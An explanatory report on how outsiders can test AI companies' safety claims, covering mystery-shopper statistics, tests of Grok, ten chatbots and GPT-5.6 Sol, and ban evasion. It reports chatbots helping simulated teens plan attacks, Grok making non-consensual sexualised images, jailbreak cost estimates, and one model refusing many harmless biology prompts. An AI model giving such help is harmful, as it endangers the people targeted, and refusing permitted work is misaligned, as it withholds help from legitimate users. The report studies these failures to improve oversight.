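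The tester watches each account for several weeks because a ban can come days after a request. The app may refuse a request and the company may leave the account open, or the app may write a phishing message on Monday and the company may ban the account on Thursday. In the second case, the company enforced its policy, but too late to stop that message. The tester also watches accounts that sent only harmless versions of the same requests. If the company bans those accounts just as often, something other than the planted violations is causing the bans.

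Before sending anything, the tester registers the scenarios, the number of trials, the grading guide and the result that would count against the company. Without this record, a tester could stop the test as soon as the failure count looked bad, or drop inconvenient trials as errors. The plan can stay sealed until the test is over. Allred and colleagues registered their design and analysis with a research consortium in advance, including their plan to compare tax havens with other countries.

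### How many failures refute a claim

If the app blocks 95% of the planted violations, 100 independent trials will produce 5 failures on average, and 10 or more about 3% of the time by chance. A tester who decides in advance to reject the claim if there are 10 or more failures therefore has about a 3% risk of accusing a company whose claim is exactly true.

The test must also be able to catch a false claim, and 100 trials are not always enough:

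| True block rate | Chance of 10 or more failures in 100 trials | Chance of 23 or more failures in 300 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3% | 3% |
| 90% | 55% | 93% |
| 85% | 94% | over 99% |
| 80% | over 99% | over 99% |

A company that claims to block 95% of violations but blocks only 90% lets through twice as many as it advertises. It would still pass the smaller test almost half the time, so a pass doesn't confirm the claim. Five failures in 100 trials are compatible with a true block rate anywhere from about 89% to 98%.

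Testing several categories raises the risk of a false accusation. If a company makes ten claims that are all exactly true, and the tester applies the 10-failure rule to each, there is about a 25% chance that at least one claim will appear false. Grading mistakes also raise this risk. If graders wrongly mark 3% of blocked requests as failures, an honest company's expected number of failures rises from 5 to about 8, and its chance of reaching 10 rises from 3% to 26%.

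Ruling out very rare failures takes far more trials. Kaur calculates that a tester needs 299 clean results in a row to rule out a failure rate of 1% with a 5% risk of error. By the same formula, a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. Kaur argues that below some failure rate no feasible number of trials is enough, and the case for safety must rest on other kinds of evidence. A few hundred trials can answer a useful question about phishing, but not about help with biological weapons, where one success could be a disaster.

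### Repeats of one scenario

All these figures assume independent trials. Five submissions of the same scenario aren't independent, because safeguards that detect a fake delivery notice once will probably detect it again.

Statisticians use the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, to measure the information lost by repeating scenarios. Here m is the number of trials per scenario, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between repeats. This correlation is 0 when repeats of a scenario resemble one another no more than different scenarios do, and 1 when all repeats of a scenario have the same result. Dividing the total number of trials by the design effect gives the number of independent trials that would be equally informative.

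If a test runs 20 scenarios with 5 trials each and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 3, and the 100 trials are equivalent to about 33 independent ones. If ρ is 1, they are equivalent to only 20, and 10 failures means that 2 of the 20 scenarios got through. With a true block rate of 95%, two or more scenarios would get through 26% of the time, so a tester who treated the trials as independent would think the 10 failures were much stronger evidence against that rate than they were.

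The mental-health audit ran each of its 30 profiles three times on each chatbot, or 90 conversations per chatbot. With a ρ of 0.5, those would give as much information as 45 independent conversations. The real correlation varies with the product and the type of request. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) repeated potentially harmful requests to small models and found that a single try agreed with the result of repeated tries 92.5% of the time, which suggests a fairly high correlation, at least for those models. The study recommends at least three tries per request, which makes sense for learning how a model handles that particular request. Someone estimating a block rate across all phishing would usually learn more by spending the money on new scenarios.

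*May I Buy a Pack of Marlboros, Please?* (Lee, Gregory and colleagues, 2016) reviews research on undercover tobacco purchases, including a Colorado study that sent teenagers to the same 671 shops twice. On the first visit 16.8% of shops sold to them, and on the second 15.7% did. Over the two visits, 25.3% of shops broke the law at least once. That figure would have been about 30% if the results of the two visits had been independent, and about 17% if every shop had behaved the same way both times. The results imply a ρ of roughly one third. They also show that many shops that passed one inspection would have failed another.

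Trials can also resemble each other because they share a writer, an account or a day. In a Massachusetts study in the same review, three teenage boys followed the same instructions, but their success rates ranged from 26.5% to 88.4%. The results of an AI test that relied on one skilled writer could reflect the writer's skill rather than the strength of the developer's safeguards. Trials on the same account or day can fail for a shared reason, such as the developer restricting the account or updating a classifier overnight. The tester can spread the trials across writers, accounts and days, and should calculate the margin of error from the number of separate scenarios, not the number of messages.

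### Planted violations and real ones

The main weakness of a mystery-shopper test is that it measures recall on planted violations, which may differ from what real offenders send. Tobacco research shows how much this difference can matter.

The standard undercover tobacco buyer is a well-dressed non-smoker who has never met the clerk. *Is the standard compliance check protocol a valid measure*, a 2001 study by DiFranza, Savageau and Bouchard, compared such buyers with underage smokers who behaved as they normally would. The smokers had 5.7 times the odds of getting a sale. If shops sold to 10% of the standard buyers, that would mean selling to about 39% of the smokers, though the estimate is very uncertain, with a margin of error from 14% to 71%. But Lee and colleagues also describe an experiment in which non-smoking teenagers raised their odds of a sale 5.5-fold by first visiting the shop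 four times to buy small items and chat with the clerk.

A tester's age also affects the results. California's violation rate rose from 5.4% in 2018, when the state used buyers aged 15 and 16, to 17.9% in 2019, when it switched to buyers aged 18 to 20. The change of buyers probably explains most of the increase, though shops may also have become somewhat more careless. Anyone who overlooked the buyers' ages would have concluded that enforcement had collapsed.

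Mystery-shopper tests of AI products could err in either direction. Testers may write blunter requests than an experienced fraudster would, which makes the safeguards look better than they are. But a real fraudster's account may have a long history of suspicious behaviour that human reviewers would notice. A tester's account lacks that history, so the test could understate how well the company enforces its policy.

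To make the scenarios realistic, testers usually model them on documented cases. OpenAI and Anthropic publish accounts of misuse they have disrupted, which show what some offenders asked for and how they broke the work into steps. These accounts cover only the offenders that the companies caught, so a test built entirely from them would probably overstate recall. Court records, victims' complaints and journalists' investigations can supply cases that came to light in other ways. Testers can also have fraud investigators write the requests or review them for realism.

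A company might object that the scenarios are unrealistic. If the test found many failures, this objection is weak when the requests were crude, because real offenders would presumably be at least as good at getting past the safeguards. It is stronger when the testers were unusually skilled. It is also more convincing if the company raises it before seeing the results. An independent expert could review the scenarios in advance and record which ones seem unlikely, so that the tester can report the block rate with and without them.

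Reusing scenarios makes comparisons over time fairer, provided the personas and grading also stay the same. But the company may learn to recognise the old requests, so testers should add some new ones in each round and report the results for old and new requests separately. If the block rate rises only for the old requests, the company has probably fixed those examples without improving its safeguards much.

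### Keeping the test from doing harm

Testers should never request anything that is illegal to possess, such as images of child sexual abuse, and they should not publish dangerous output. They can report the category, the number of trials and the failure rate without printing the answers or the prompts that produced them.

In other fields, testers have often been able to stop before the harmful step. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment in 157 shops in which the same 16-year-old either paid for the cigarettes or, once the clerk had rung up the sale, pretended not to have enough money. The sale rates were 61% and 68% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. The shell-company researchers withdrew once a firm had told them which documents it wanted. In an earlier study, one of them had continued to the final step with 45 firms, and none changed its requirements during the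 process.

An AI test can't copy this exactly, because a chatbot that agrees to write a phishing message often writes it in the same reply. The tester can end the conversation as soon as the outcome is clear, store the text securely and never send it to anyone. Some requests can also involve an invented target. A phishing message that imitates a non-existent bank is of little use to a thief, although the safeguards may be less strict when the bank isn't real.

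The Swedish study *Compliance Checks Decrease Cigarette Sales Rates to Pseudo-Underaged Mystery Shoppers* (Feltmann, Gripenberg and Elgán, 2022) used another way to test a safeguard without committing the offence. Its mystery shoppers were 18-year-olds who looked younger and tried to buy cigarettes without ID. They were old enough to buy them, but a careful clerk would still have refused. The equivalent for an AI product is a request that clearly breaks the usage policy but whose answer would do little damage if it leaked.

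Testers also take up other people's time. Allred and colleagues justified deceiving firms partly by arguing that each reply took only 5 to 10 minutes and that no other method would have produced reliable answers. They also removed the firms' names from their data. An AI company's human reviewers may spend time on planted violations instead of real ones, which is a reason to keep the test no larger than the arithmetic requires. Testers should also avoid scenarios in which someone appears about to hurt a particular person, because OpenAI notifies the police about imminent and credible threats.

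Because of these limits, mystery shoppers can't test for some of the most serious misuse. A tester posing as a customer can find out whether an app writes phishing messages, but shouldn't try to obtain working instructions for a biological weapon. Testing for that requires specialists with secure facilities and the developer's agreement, even though the developer will know that a test is under way.

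## Outside tests of AI products that bear on developers' claims

In January 2026, Elon Musk's social media company X announced curbs on the sexualised images that people were making with the chatbot Grok. Nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain then ran a small mystery-shopper test to see whether Grok would still make such images. Their report, published in the Irish Examiner as *Grok still produces sexualized images*, describes a clear result, but one that only partly concerns what X had promised.

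### Grok in public and in private

X promised to block Grok from generating sexualised images in public posts on X, and to add further restrictions in unspecified jurisdictions "where such content is illegal".

The reporters uploaded fully clothed photos of themselves and each other to the Grok chatbot and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. In their cover stories, the person in the photo was a friend, colleague or stranger who had not consented. To limit possible harm, they used their own pictures and never asked for full nudity or sex acts, which could fall under American law on abusive AI images.

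Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced the images in 45 of 55 tries. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporter had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 the reporter had said the purpose was to degrade the person. In a second round on 27 and 28 January, Grok produced images in 29 of 43 tries.

The success rate fell from 82% to 67%, but this is weak evidence that xAI, which develops Grok, had tightened its safeguards. If nothing had changed, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 10% of the time. The figures are compatible with anything from a fall of 32 percentage points to a rise of 3. That range is too narrow because it assumes the attempts were independent, and at least one reporter followed a success with a more extreme request about the same person. X and xAI did not say whether they had changed anything between the rounds.

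Grok failed to produce the requested images in 24 of the 98 tries, but only seven of those failures came with a message that the request was inappropriate. The others produced no response, a generic error message, or pictures of a different, apparently invented person. The block rate over both rounds was 24% if all 24 failures count as blocks, or 7% if only the explicit refusals do. The reporters could not always establish why a try had failed, so the safeguards' true block rate could be anywhere between those figures.

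Neither figure contradicts X's promise about public posts. The reporters found that Grok's public account was no longer producing sexualised images in the same volume, so the curbs seem to have had some effect there. Outsiders can't tell whether X kept its second promise, because it never named the jurisdictions covered. A London reporter got sexualised images of a male colleague after telling Grok that the colleague had been abused as a child and did not consent. A British lawyer told Reuters that users who create such images can face prosecution in Britain. If X counted Britain among those jurisdictions and the restriction was already in force, that one result broke the promise.

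Reuters also sent the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, which all declined. This makes it hard to argue that the requests were too ambiguous for a safeguard to recognise. xAI answered the reporters' questions with the words "Legacy Media Lies" and did not make that argument.

### A dispute over the developer interface

Developers can also dispute a test's results if the testers used a different interface from the one most customers use. In November 2026, NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* reported that the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had commissioned a test of seven chatbots on the practicalities of voting. About a third of Claude's answers were wrong or out of date. Anthropic replied that part of the test had gone through its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit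 said it had got comparable results on the web interface.

The same dispute could arise over any test of misuse, even though a wrong answer about voting isn't a violation by the user. Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, since safeguards differ between interfaces. But it would be more convincing without the "may", because Anthropic, unlike the nonprofit, can find out which safeguards were running on its own interface.

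The nonprofit gave the right kind of answer, but its strength depends on how many questions the testers repeated on the web. Asking about 80 questions on the web and 80 through the developer interface would usually be enough to tell an error rate of one in three from one in seven, which was roughly the average for the seven chatbots. A tester who plans this comparison from the start can automate most of the work through the developer interface and still know whether the result applies to ordinary customers.

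### Ten chatbots and planned attacks

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online harm, ran a larger test with CNN and published it in March 2026 as *Killer Apps*. As Hart wrote in The Verge, AI companies had repeatedly promised safeguards for younger users. The promises were general and included no block rate that an outsider could try to reproduce.

Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that researchers tested ten chatbots in November and December 2025 through accounts posing as 13-year-old boys. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* adds that they had one account in the United States and one in Ireland, ran 18 scenarios and collected 720 responses. The scenarios included school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings. In each, the supposed teenager showed an interest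 in violence before asking about places to target and weapons to use.

Collecting My Thoughts' *Summary of a report on 10 chatbots to assist in violent crimes*, a blog post that reproduces the report's key findings, gives these results:

| Chatbot | Result |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | Assisted in 100% of responses |
| Meta AI | Assisted in 97% |
| ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek, Character.AI, Replika | Each assisted in more than 50% |
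| Snapchat's My AI | Refused in 54% |
| Claude | Refused in 68% |

The ten chatbots assisted in about 75% of responses on average, which implies that the six in the middle row assisted in roughly 80%. Claude also discouraged the user from violence in 76% of its responses. The average for all ten was 12%, so the other nine averaged about 5%.

These percentages are less precise than they look. If the researchers divided the 720 responses equally, each chatbot gave 72, or four per scenario. If responses to the same scenario had a correlation of 0.5, the design effect would be 2.5, and the 72 responses would be equivalent to about 29 independent ones. Desmarais (2026), reporting for Euronews, counts nine scenarios instead of 18, probably because the researchers ran each one in an American and a European version. If the two versions were close copies, each chatbot gave eight related responses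 per scenario, and at the same correlation its 72 responses would be equivalent to only 16 independent ones.

The small number of trials hardly matters for Perplexity, because no refusals in even 16 independent trials would rule out a refusal rate above about 17%. It matters a great deal for My AI. Even on the more generous count of 29 independent trials, its 54% refusal rate could reflect a true rate anywhere from 36% to 72%. CCDH's headline that eight in ten chatbots typically assist people planning attacks could easily have been nine in ten with a different set of scenarios.

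My AI's position is also odd because Gizmodo describes the product as "just a ChatGPT wrapper", yet ChatGPT assisted in most of its own responses. If that description is right, the difference may be due to Snapchat's own instructions and filters, or to chance.

OpenAI called the method "flawed and misleading". Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* describes how the researchers planted clues for the chatbots to pick up, such as racist remarks and incel terminology. These clues may have made the scenarios unrealistic, since a real attacker might hide his intentions, but they would also have made the test easier for the chatbots. Copilot wrote "I need to be careful here" before giving detailed advice about rifles, so a missed clue can't explain that failure.

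OpenAI has a better case on the grading. CCDH applied its own standard of "actionable assistance", and one of its main examples against ChatGPT is an answer that supplied maps of a high-school campus, which the school may well publish itself. Counting that answer as a failure is reasonable when the user has just shown an interest in school violence, but it is a much milder failure than Gemini telling a user who was discussing synagogue attacks which shrapnel is more lethal. A single rate that combines the two can't show how much dangerous help a chatbot gave. CCDH could have answered much of this objection by grading severity separately and adding a matching harmless version of each scenario.

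On balance, OpenAI's objection weakens the exact percentages much more than it weakens the finding that most of these products helped. A large share of the middle six products' failures would have to be regraded as passes before their average failure rate fell below half.

Google objected that CCDH had tested an old model. Both Google and OpenAI said they had introduced new models since the test, which ended at least two months before publication. The results still describe the Gemini model available to a teenager in December 2025, though they shouldn't be quoted as a description of Gemini in March 2026. If releasing a newer model fully answered the findings, a company that releases one every few months would never have to accept an outside result. Google could have made its case by running the same scenarios on the new model and letting CCDH grade the answers. Meta instead told CNN that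 it had taken steps to fix the problem.

A newer model isn't always safer, either. CCDH had earlier asked ChatGPT a set of questions about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and drugs, and judged 43% of the responses harmful. After OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and described it as safer, CCDH asked the same questions again and judged 53% harmful, according to Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European Union website on children's safety online. Being confident that a rise of that size wasn't chance would require about 190 independent responses from each version. Still, the retest doesn't support the claim that ChatGPT had become safer on these subjects.

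### Two scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

Among these outside tests, SecureBio's test of GPT-5.6 Sol came closest to checking a published figure. The model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and correctly answered 99% of safe ones, according to the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. OpenAI's own scores for risky prompts were above 90%.

SecureBio used BioTIER, its own set of 542 prompts, described in *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026). Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the prompts by hand, and reviewers had to approve each one unanimously. A model serving the general public should refuse 398 of the prompts and answer the other 144. The software sends each prompt ten times, with no follow-up and no jailbreak. Three small AI models then vote on whether each answer contains the substance of what the user asked for.

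| | SecureBio's BioTIER | OpenAI's refusal test | OpenAI's monitor test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky prompts | 66% refused | 94.3% of severe and 91.1% of dual-use prompts handled safely | 94.8% flagged |
| Harmless prompts | 99% answered | 98.9% answered | No figure |
| Safeguards tested | Probably the model and the filters | The model alone | The monitor alone |
| Source of prompts | Outside specialists | Invented prompts, testers' attacks and real use | Real use, investigators' cases and invented prompts |
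| A success is | No substantive answer | An answer within OpenAI's policy | A flag from the monitor |

The table lists the filters as "probably" on during BioTIER because SecureBio doesn't state this outright in its summary. OpenAI turned off its biological content filters for SecureBio's tests of what the model could do. SecureBio ran BioTIER separately, after OpenAI had released the model to a limited group of trusted organisations on 26 June 2026, and called it an assessment of the model's safeguards. SecureBio's usual method also counts a stop by a developer's filter as a refusal. This suggests that the filters were on, in whatever form those early customers had them.

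If they were on, the gap is more puzzling than the figures alone suggest. A dangerous prompt would have had to get past both the model and the monitor, so the combined score should have been higher than either of OpenAI's. Chance can't explain the gap, since the margin of error on 398 prompts is only about 5 percentage points. The difficulty of the prompts doesn't obviously explain it either, because OpenAI deliberately filled its monitor test with difficult cases, whereas SecureBio asked its questions without trying to get around the safeguards.

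The most likely explanation is that the two organisations disagree about which prompts a model should refuse. Of the 398 prompts that SecureBio wants refused, 249 concern knowledge that could contribute to a catastrophe. The other 149 concern legitimate research that someone could exploit, which SecureBio would open to verified scientists but not to the general public. A score of 66% means about 263 refusals. The model could have refused every catastrophic prompt and only 14 of the research prompts, which would mostly reflect a disagreement about policy. It could also have refused every research prompt and fewer than half of the catastrophic ones, which would be alarming.

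The grading differs too. Marshall and colleagues count any substantive answer as a failure, even if it is incomplete or comes with warnings, and they don't check its accuracy. They therefore treat the failure rate as an upper limit on how much dangerous information a model gives away. OpenAI checks whether the answer breaks OpenAI's own policy, so a partial answer that omits the dangerous details can pass.

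Another explanation, which reflects less well on OpenAI, is that SecureBio's specialists may have thought of dangerous requests that OpenAI hadn't. OpenAI trains its models on invented examples and examples from real use, and it tests refusals partly on held-back examples of the same kinds. A model usually does better on questions that resemble its training material than on questions written by outsiders.

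So the results don't contradict each other, because OpenAI's figures describe its own prompts under its own policy. But there is now good reason to doubt that the 94.8% means OpenAI stops about 95% of dangerous biology questions. OpenAI could do much to settle the matter by applying its policy to the roughly 135 prompts that the model answered. If it judged most of the answers acceptable, the dispute would be about what the policy should allow. If it judged most of them violations, its test sets would be missing a large class of misuse.

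The two sets of results are almost identical on harmless questions, which is good independent support for OpenAI's claim that the model rarely refuses legitimate biology requests.

Marshall and colleagues ran BioTIER on 52 models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked first, refusing 96.4% of the risky prompts, but it answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones. Most of the harmless prompts it refused were close to the boundary with risky ones. A single topic accounted for more than 40% of the four best models' failures, and most of the 52 models answered every question on it. Either the whole industry has overlooked a danger or most developers don't agree with SecureBio that the topic is dangerous.

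Companies can remove the differences in prompts and labels by running the outsiders' test themselves. The developer of a model called Beam did so in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which reports that Beam scored 64.6% on the same 398 prompts, second among the 13 models compared. SecureBio could now repeat that measurement to check it. The ranking is less informative than the score. Eight configurations of Claude scored above 90% in SecureBio's study, so Beam's comparison included at most one of them, unless their scores had since fallen a long way.

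### Retests, and claims that held up

Even with identical prompts and grading, a second test can give a very different answer. Marshall and colleagues repeated BioTIER on four models in July 2026, only weeks after the first run:

| Model | Risky prompts refused, first run | Risky prompts refused, 2 July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
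| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

Some of the safeguards had evidently changed, even though the models had the same names. In the first run, none of Gemini's refusals came from a filter on Google's developer interface. In July nearly all of them did, and Gemini's performance on harmless questions had barely dropped. An outsider who tested Gemini in May and a Google employee who quoted the July figure could have disputed each other's results even though both were correct.

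LatchBio tests AI models on biological research, using a benchmark that mixes routine laboratory tasks with disguised dangerous ones. It similarly found that the latest version of Grok 4.6 did much better than the versions it had tested earlier. The latest version was the only model to get more than half of both kinds of task right in every software set-up, and nearly all its refusals came from the model itself. The benchmark doesn't test sexualised images, but the results show that an unfavourable finding about one of xAI's safeguards doesn't necessarily apply to the others.

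Outside tests can also support a company's claim. OpenAI says it wants finding a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 to take an attacker considerable time and effort. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI found none for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 below an estimated cost of $14,000. The UK's AI Security Institute found such jailbreaks, but it had inside access that an ordinary attacker lacks. OpenAI's claim may therefore hold for outsiders but not for anyone who learns how the safeguards work.

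### When an outside result contradicts a company figure

An outside result contradicts a company's figure only if the two match on the details that make a claim testable (category, surface, period and labelling standard) and on the version of the model. They also have to differ by more than chance would explain.

The category has to be narrow enough to mean the same thing to both sides. "Biology" was too broad for GPT-5.6 Sol because it covered both knowledge that could enable a catastrophe and ordinary research with some potential for misuse.

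A model's name alone doesn't identify the version that was tested. In August 2026 OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna while the July versions remained in use in Codex and another product, Work. OpenAI measured the new versions' safety at their lowest reasoning settings, because most people use those, whereas SecureBio runs BioTIER at the highest setting available. Testers should therefore record the model's name, the settings, the product and the dates of every trial. A company that says it has fixed a problem should give the date of the fix.

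Agreeing on the labelling standard is the hardest condition to meet, because the company and the tester may honestly disagree about what counts as a violation. They can find out how much this matters by grading a sample of each other's conversations. If the tester counts 30 failures in 100 trials and the company's graders accept 25 of them, those 25 are failures by the company's own rules and only five are in dispute.

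Testing a different version of a product doesn't always explain why an outsider's result is worse than the developer's. Suppose a developer reports that its API blocks 95% of a set of prompts with some filters off, and an outsider finds that the consumer app blocks 80% of the same prompts with every filter on. The extra filters should have made the app's block rate higher, so the developer still has to explain why it was lower.

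Some claims need far less matching because they allow no exceptions. If a company promises that its image generator will never undress a real person in a given country, one properly documented picture from that country refutes the claim.

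## Repeat offenders and ban evasion

Unlike a refusal, which withholds one answer, a ban is supposed to stop a person from misusing the model at all. It fails if the person opens another account and continues, which is called ban evasion. A count of bans therefore means little without a rough estimate of how many banned people come back.

Suppose a fraudster takes two days to open a new account after each ban, and the company takes 30 days to ban the new one. The company bans this person about 11 times a year, yet the fraudster can use the product 94% of the time. If the company bans each new account after three days instead, it issues 73 bans a year and the fraudster's access falls to 60%. A reader who saw only the total would probably assume the company had caught 73 people. The 11.4 million bans that Anthropic reported for early 2026 may likewise have involved far fewer people.

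### Accounts, devices, people and groups

Developers ban accounts because accounts are what they can see, but many people can share an account, and an organisation can spread its activity across many of them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an account that was used to draft a grant application for poxvirus research and turned out to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers of a reseller. It also describes a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts used by a single company, Alibaba.

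Counting devices has similar problems, because families and libraries share computers and one person may own several. In early November 2026, OpenAI began to limit how many paid accounts could use the same device or payment card, according to Chinese technology publication 机器之心's article on a wave of bans, *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026). Someone who reaches that limit could be running a scam or paying for a household.

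If a company bans one member of a scam ring and a colleague takes over, the ban achieves very little, even though no banned person has returned. Conversely, a few abusive users can get an entire business into trouble, because Anthropic bases its warnings to API customers on violations across the whole account.

Once a company has chosen its unit, it can measure five things. Here the unit is a person:

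| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Recidivism rate | Share of sanctioned people who commit another violation within a stated period |
| Ban-evasion rate | Share of banned people who return through another account within a stated period |
| Time to return | Time from the ban to the first use of another account |
| Time to re-detection | Time from that first use until the company recognises the person |
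| Linking recall | Share of returning people whom the company recognises |

Recidivism and ban evasion overlap, but either can occur without the other. A user who repeats an offence on the same account after a warning is a recidivist but hasn't evaded a ban. A banned user who comes back and only asks for recipes has evaded a ban without violating the usage policy again.

The two time measures are easy to get wrong. Someone banned last week has had only a week to return, so a company should follow everyone it banned in a given month for the same number of days. Time to re-detection is worse because the company can calculate it only for people it recognised. If 100 people return and the company spots 20 of them after a median of five days but never notices the other 80, it can report a five-day median even though most of the 100 are still using the product.

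### The returns a company doesn't see

Suppose a company bans 10,000 people and detects 400 of them returning within 90 days. It could truthfully publish a ban-evasion rate of 4%. But if it detects only one in five returning people, 2,000 came back and the true rate is 20%.

If every match is correct, the true rate is the observed rate divided by linking recall, the share of returning people the company recognises. An observed rate of 4% would mean a true rate of 8% if the company recognised half of them, and 40% if it recognised a tenth. Without an estimate of linking recall, a reader knows only that the true rate is between 4% and 100%.

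Now suppose the company improves both its bans and its ability to recognise people:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People banned | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| People who returned within 90 days | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Linking recall | 20% | 60% |
| Returning people recognised | 400 | 600 |
| Published ban-evasion rate | 4% | 6% |
| Returning people not recognised | 1,600 | 400 |

The published rate has risen by half, while the number of people who returned unnoticed has fallen by three-quarters. A newspaper comparing the two published rates would report that ban evasion had worsened. Rewarding staff for a low rate would also give them a reason to stop looking for returning users, because a company that recognises none of them can report a ban-evasion rate of zero.

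Like recall for violations, linking recall is hard to measure because the company has no list of what it missed.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia: two relatives at home, and five children and a staff member at the local secondary school. On 26 February, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister about the perpetrator's use of ChatGPT.

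In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system detected an account belonging to the perpetrator and sent it to human reviewers. OpenAI banned the account for violating its usage policy. It didn't tell the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence.

O'Leary said OpenAI had a system for identifying people who tried to return after a ban, including a ban for violent activities. But OpenAI discovered the perpetrator's second ChatGPT account only after the perpetrator's name became public. It then gave the account to the police.

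The case proves that the system can miss a kind of offender it was specifically meant to catch, but it doesn't show how often that happens. A system that recognised 95% of returning people would still miss one in 20, and this could have been one of those misses. The case also wasn't picked at random, since OpenAI went looking because of the killings. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other people banned for violent content came back, or how many of them the system caught.

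It's also unclear which safeguard failed. OpenAI could have stopped the second account by recognising its owner, or by detecting new violations without knowing who the owner was. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, describes later findings by Mark Follman, a *Mother Jones* journalist who reviewed large parts of the perpetrator's ChatGPT history. The two accounts contained long fantasies about mass killing and discussions of firearms and explosives, and the last exchanges were on the day of the attack.

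According to Follman, the perpetrator also used the second account to tell ChatGPT what had happened to the first. If so, the conversation itself contained evidence of ban evasion, whatever the registration details showed. Follman asked OpenAI whether its systems had ever flagged the second account, and the company declined to answer. An answer would help show whether OpenAI needed better detection or better review of the accounts it had flagged.

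O'Leary promised that OpenAI would strengthen its detection of repeat offenders, prioritize the most dangerous ones, and periodically reassess the thresholds its automated systems use for violent activities. She also said that, under its revised criteria, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account today. OpenAI has since said that it has improved its detection of repeat offenders, but O'Leary set no targets or deadlines for her promises. The most useful figure OpenAI could publish is its linking recall for people banned over violence, meaning the share of their new accounts that it connects to their banned ones, measured before and after the changes.

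More evidence may come out through the courts. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the case, and OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reports 37 legal claims. The German broadcaster DW reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has apologised for not alerting the police. His apology concerns what OpenAI did with the accounts it knew about, not how it missed one.

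### Organisations that come back

The perpetrator in Tumbler Ridge is known to have had two accounts, but organisations can have thousands. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on its answers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time, and such networks replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them.

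All three developers appear again in Anthropic's September report:

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |

If Anthropic's attributions are right, all three organisations reoffended. The evidence against MiniMax is less direct than the evidence against the other two. Anthropic says MiniMax set up a reselling service through a shell company, and infers that the service was meant to collect exchanges for training.

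DeepSeek's count is about 80 times higher in the second report, but its activity may not have grown 80-fold. The reports cover different periods, and Anthropic may have become better at identifying DeepSeek's accounts. Better attribution raises these counts, just as better linking of accounts raises a published ban-evasion rate.

The September report also gives some idea of how quickly banned organisations return. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Another operator ran a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude. Anthropic banned all the associated accounts in May 2026, and the operator had access again within days. Anthropic says it chose its most notable cases, not typical ones, so these offenders may be unusually determined. Anthropic doesn't report how often banned users in general return.

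Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against the whole organisation, which makes more sense than banning the accounts individually. OpenAI also groups accounts in some investigations. In October 2026 it announced bans on two clusters of accounts behind covert influence operations, one from Russia and one from Iran, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The Russian operators were already excluded from the product, since OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia. A follow-up on whether either group came back would be more useful for judging whether the bans worked than the number of accounts in each.

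In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence suggesting that new methods had cut the data harvested by these campaigns by around 90 to 99%. This figure is more informative than a ban count because it measures how much data the offenders obtained. However, it is still hard for an outsider to check, and it probably leaves out any harvesting that Anthropic didn't detect. For example, if detected harvesting fell from 100 million exchanges a month to 5 million while undetected harvesting rose from 20 million to 40 million, the company would report a 95% reduction, but the real reduction would be about 63%.

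### What outsiders can measure

The most direct test of linking recall needs the developer's agreement. Volunteers open accounts, the developer bans them by arrangement, and each volunteer later registers again under the same name, without hiding anything. The developer records these bans like any others and keeps the volunteers' identities from the team that looks for returning users. An outside tester counts how many volunteers the developer recognises within, say, 30 days.

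If the company recognises 60 of 100 volunteers who return openly, its linking recall for such people is 60%, with a margin of error from about 50% to 69%. Its recall for real offenders is probably lower, because they have a reason to hide. A bad result is therefore more informative than a good one. A company that recognises only 20 of the 100 volunteers almost certainly misses most people who hide, but one that recognises 95 could still miss a determined fraudster.

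The test also needs a control group of people who have never been banned, preferably including some who live with the volunteers. If the company bans many people in the control group too, its recall comes partly from banning people who share a home or a computer with an offender.

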